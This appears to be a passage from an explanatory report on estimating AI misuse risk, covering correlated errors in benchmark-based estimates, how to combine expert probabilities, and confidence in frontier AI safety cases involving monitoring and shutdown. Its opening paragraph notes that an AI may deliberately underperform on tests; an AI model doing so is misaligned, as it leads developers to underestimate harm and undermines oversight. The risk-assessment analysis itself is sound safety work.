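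In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a shared error that could outweigh all others. Benchmark scores influence the estimates for every step, so if testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI deliberately does badly, every estimate will be too low. In the first example, if the AI gives attackers a 50% chance of success at each step but the developer estimates 40% from its test results, it would cause three times as much damage as the developer expects.

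The simulation in the cyber study captures only part of this. Each run takes all its factors from one expert, which preserves the difference between experts who generally give high estimates and those who generally give low ones. But once the benchmark scores are fixed, the run draws each factor separately from that expert's ranges. The expert's uncertainties about different factors therefore partly cancel, even if the expert could be wrong about all of them in the same direction.

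Estimating every correlation would be difficult, because five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates may be too uncertain to be worth including. The methodology paper suggests adding a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a variable that influences several steps. A developer could treat the AI's true ability the same way, then vary it to see whether the decision changes.

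### Average first or multiply first?

A developer with estimates from several experts for several steps also has to decide whether to average across experts or multiply across steps first. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step a probability of 90% while the other gives each 10%. Averaging first gives 50% for each step, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's estimates first gives 72.9% and 0.1%, which average to 36.5%.

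Multiplying first is right if one expert is correct about all three steps and the developer can't tell which expert that is. This is plausible if the experts disagree because of a single underlying question, such as whether the AI's advice is reliable.

Averaging first is right if being correct about one step is no evidence of being correct about the next, perhaps because the steps involve unrelated skills. The eight possible combinations of 90% and 10% are then equally likely, and their products average 12.5%. A developer who considers both explanations of the disagreement equally likely should average the two results, which gives 24.5%.

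Averaging first can also give the higher figure. Suppose an attack has two steps, breaking into a company and collecting the ransom. A hacker gives the first step a 90% chance of success and the second 10%, while an expert on financial crime gives the reverse. Averaging first gives 25%, and multiplying first gives 9%. With two steps, the multiply-first figure minus the average-first figure equals the covariance between the experts' estimates for the two steps, which is −0.16 here. It would be +0.16 if one expert had given 90% for both steps and the other 10% for both.

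The cyber study multiplies each expert's step estimates together before combining experts, since each simulated run uses a single expert. This suits a panel whose members are generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI better than a panel of specialists, each of whom may be right only about the steps in their own field. If the specialists estimate only those steps, no expert provides a complete chain, so the developer must combine the panel's estimates for each step before multiplying.

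The order of pooling and multiplying still matters with the log-odds pool described earlier. In the three-step example, the result is 12.5% if the developer pools each step first but 4.9% if the developer multiplies first, because the second expert's joint estimate of 0.1% pulls the average down sharply. Both pools also treat the experts' estimates as competing answers. If each expert has evidence that the other lacks, the developer should combine that evidence at each step before multiplying.

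### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The developer claims that it could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

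- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days.
- The company takes the system offline within one more day.

Four side-claims state why the evidence and reasoning are good enough, so the argument has seven components. One method of calculating overall confidence multiplies the seven probabilities. Another, called the sum of doubts, adds the chances that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1. With either method, each component needs a probability of about 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues consider this very hard to achieve, especially for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a system when doing so is costly.

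They suggest using simulated experts to estimate such probabilities, and tested 50 of them on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. The experts tended to disagree more when the forecast was wrong, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Wide disagreement may therefore be a useful warning that a forecast is wrong, even though close agreement is not reassuring.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that the three smaller claims are not fully independent, because monitoring, revision and shutdown may share staff, budget and research. Assuming independence can make the overall confidence too low or too high. For illustration, they give the three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. The table does not include the side-claims.

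| Relationship between the claims | Probability that all three are true |
|---|---|
| Independent | 43% |
| Failures coincide as much as possible | 60% |
| Failures never coincide | 30% |

Failures would tend to coincide if one team did all three jobs and the main doubt was whether that team was competent. In the extreme case, the second and third claims fail only when the first does, so the whole argument is as likely to hold as its weakest claim. Failures would tend to occur separately if the three jobs competed for a fixed budget, so that money spent on monitoring left less for shutdown. In the extreme case, no two claims fail together, and the chance that at least one fails is the sum of 40%, 10% and 20%, or 70%.

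The sum-of-doubts method also gives 30%. The method works without independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it assumes it. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false, so the method gives a lower limit on the chance that all the claims are true, however they depend on each other.

When safeguards back one another up, a shared weakness makes them less reliable than a calculation assuming independence suggests, although it can make a chain of necessary claims more likely to hold. Suppose an automatic filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 1% get through. If the reviewer relies on the same warning signs as the filter, up to 10% could get through.

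Multiplication can also lower the estimate just because an argument is more detailed. If a developer who is 90% confident in a claim splits it into three parts and gives each part 90%, treating the parts as independent yields 73% for the whole claim, although nothing about the system has changed. One way to catch this is to also estimate the main claim directly and look for the reason if the two figures differ.

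Barrett and colleagues point out that a second piece of evidence for a claim helps most when it relies on a different mechanism from the first. A second test of the monitoring system may add almost nothing if it uses the same incident reports, just as several sources that rely on the same report count as one source.
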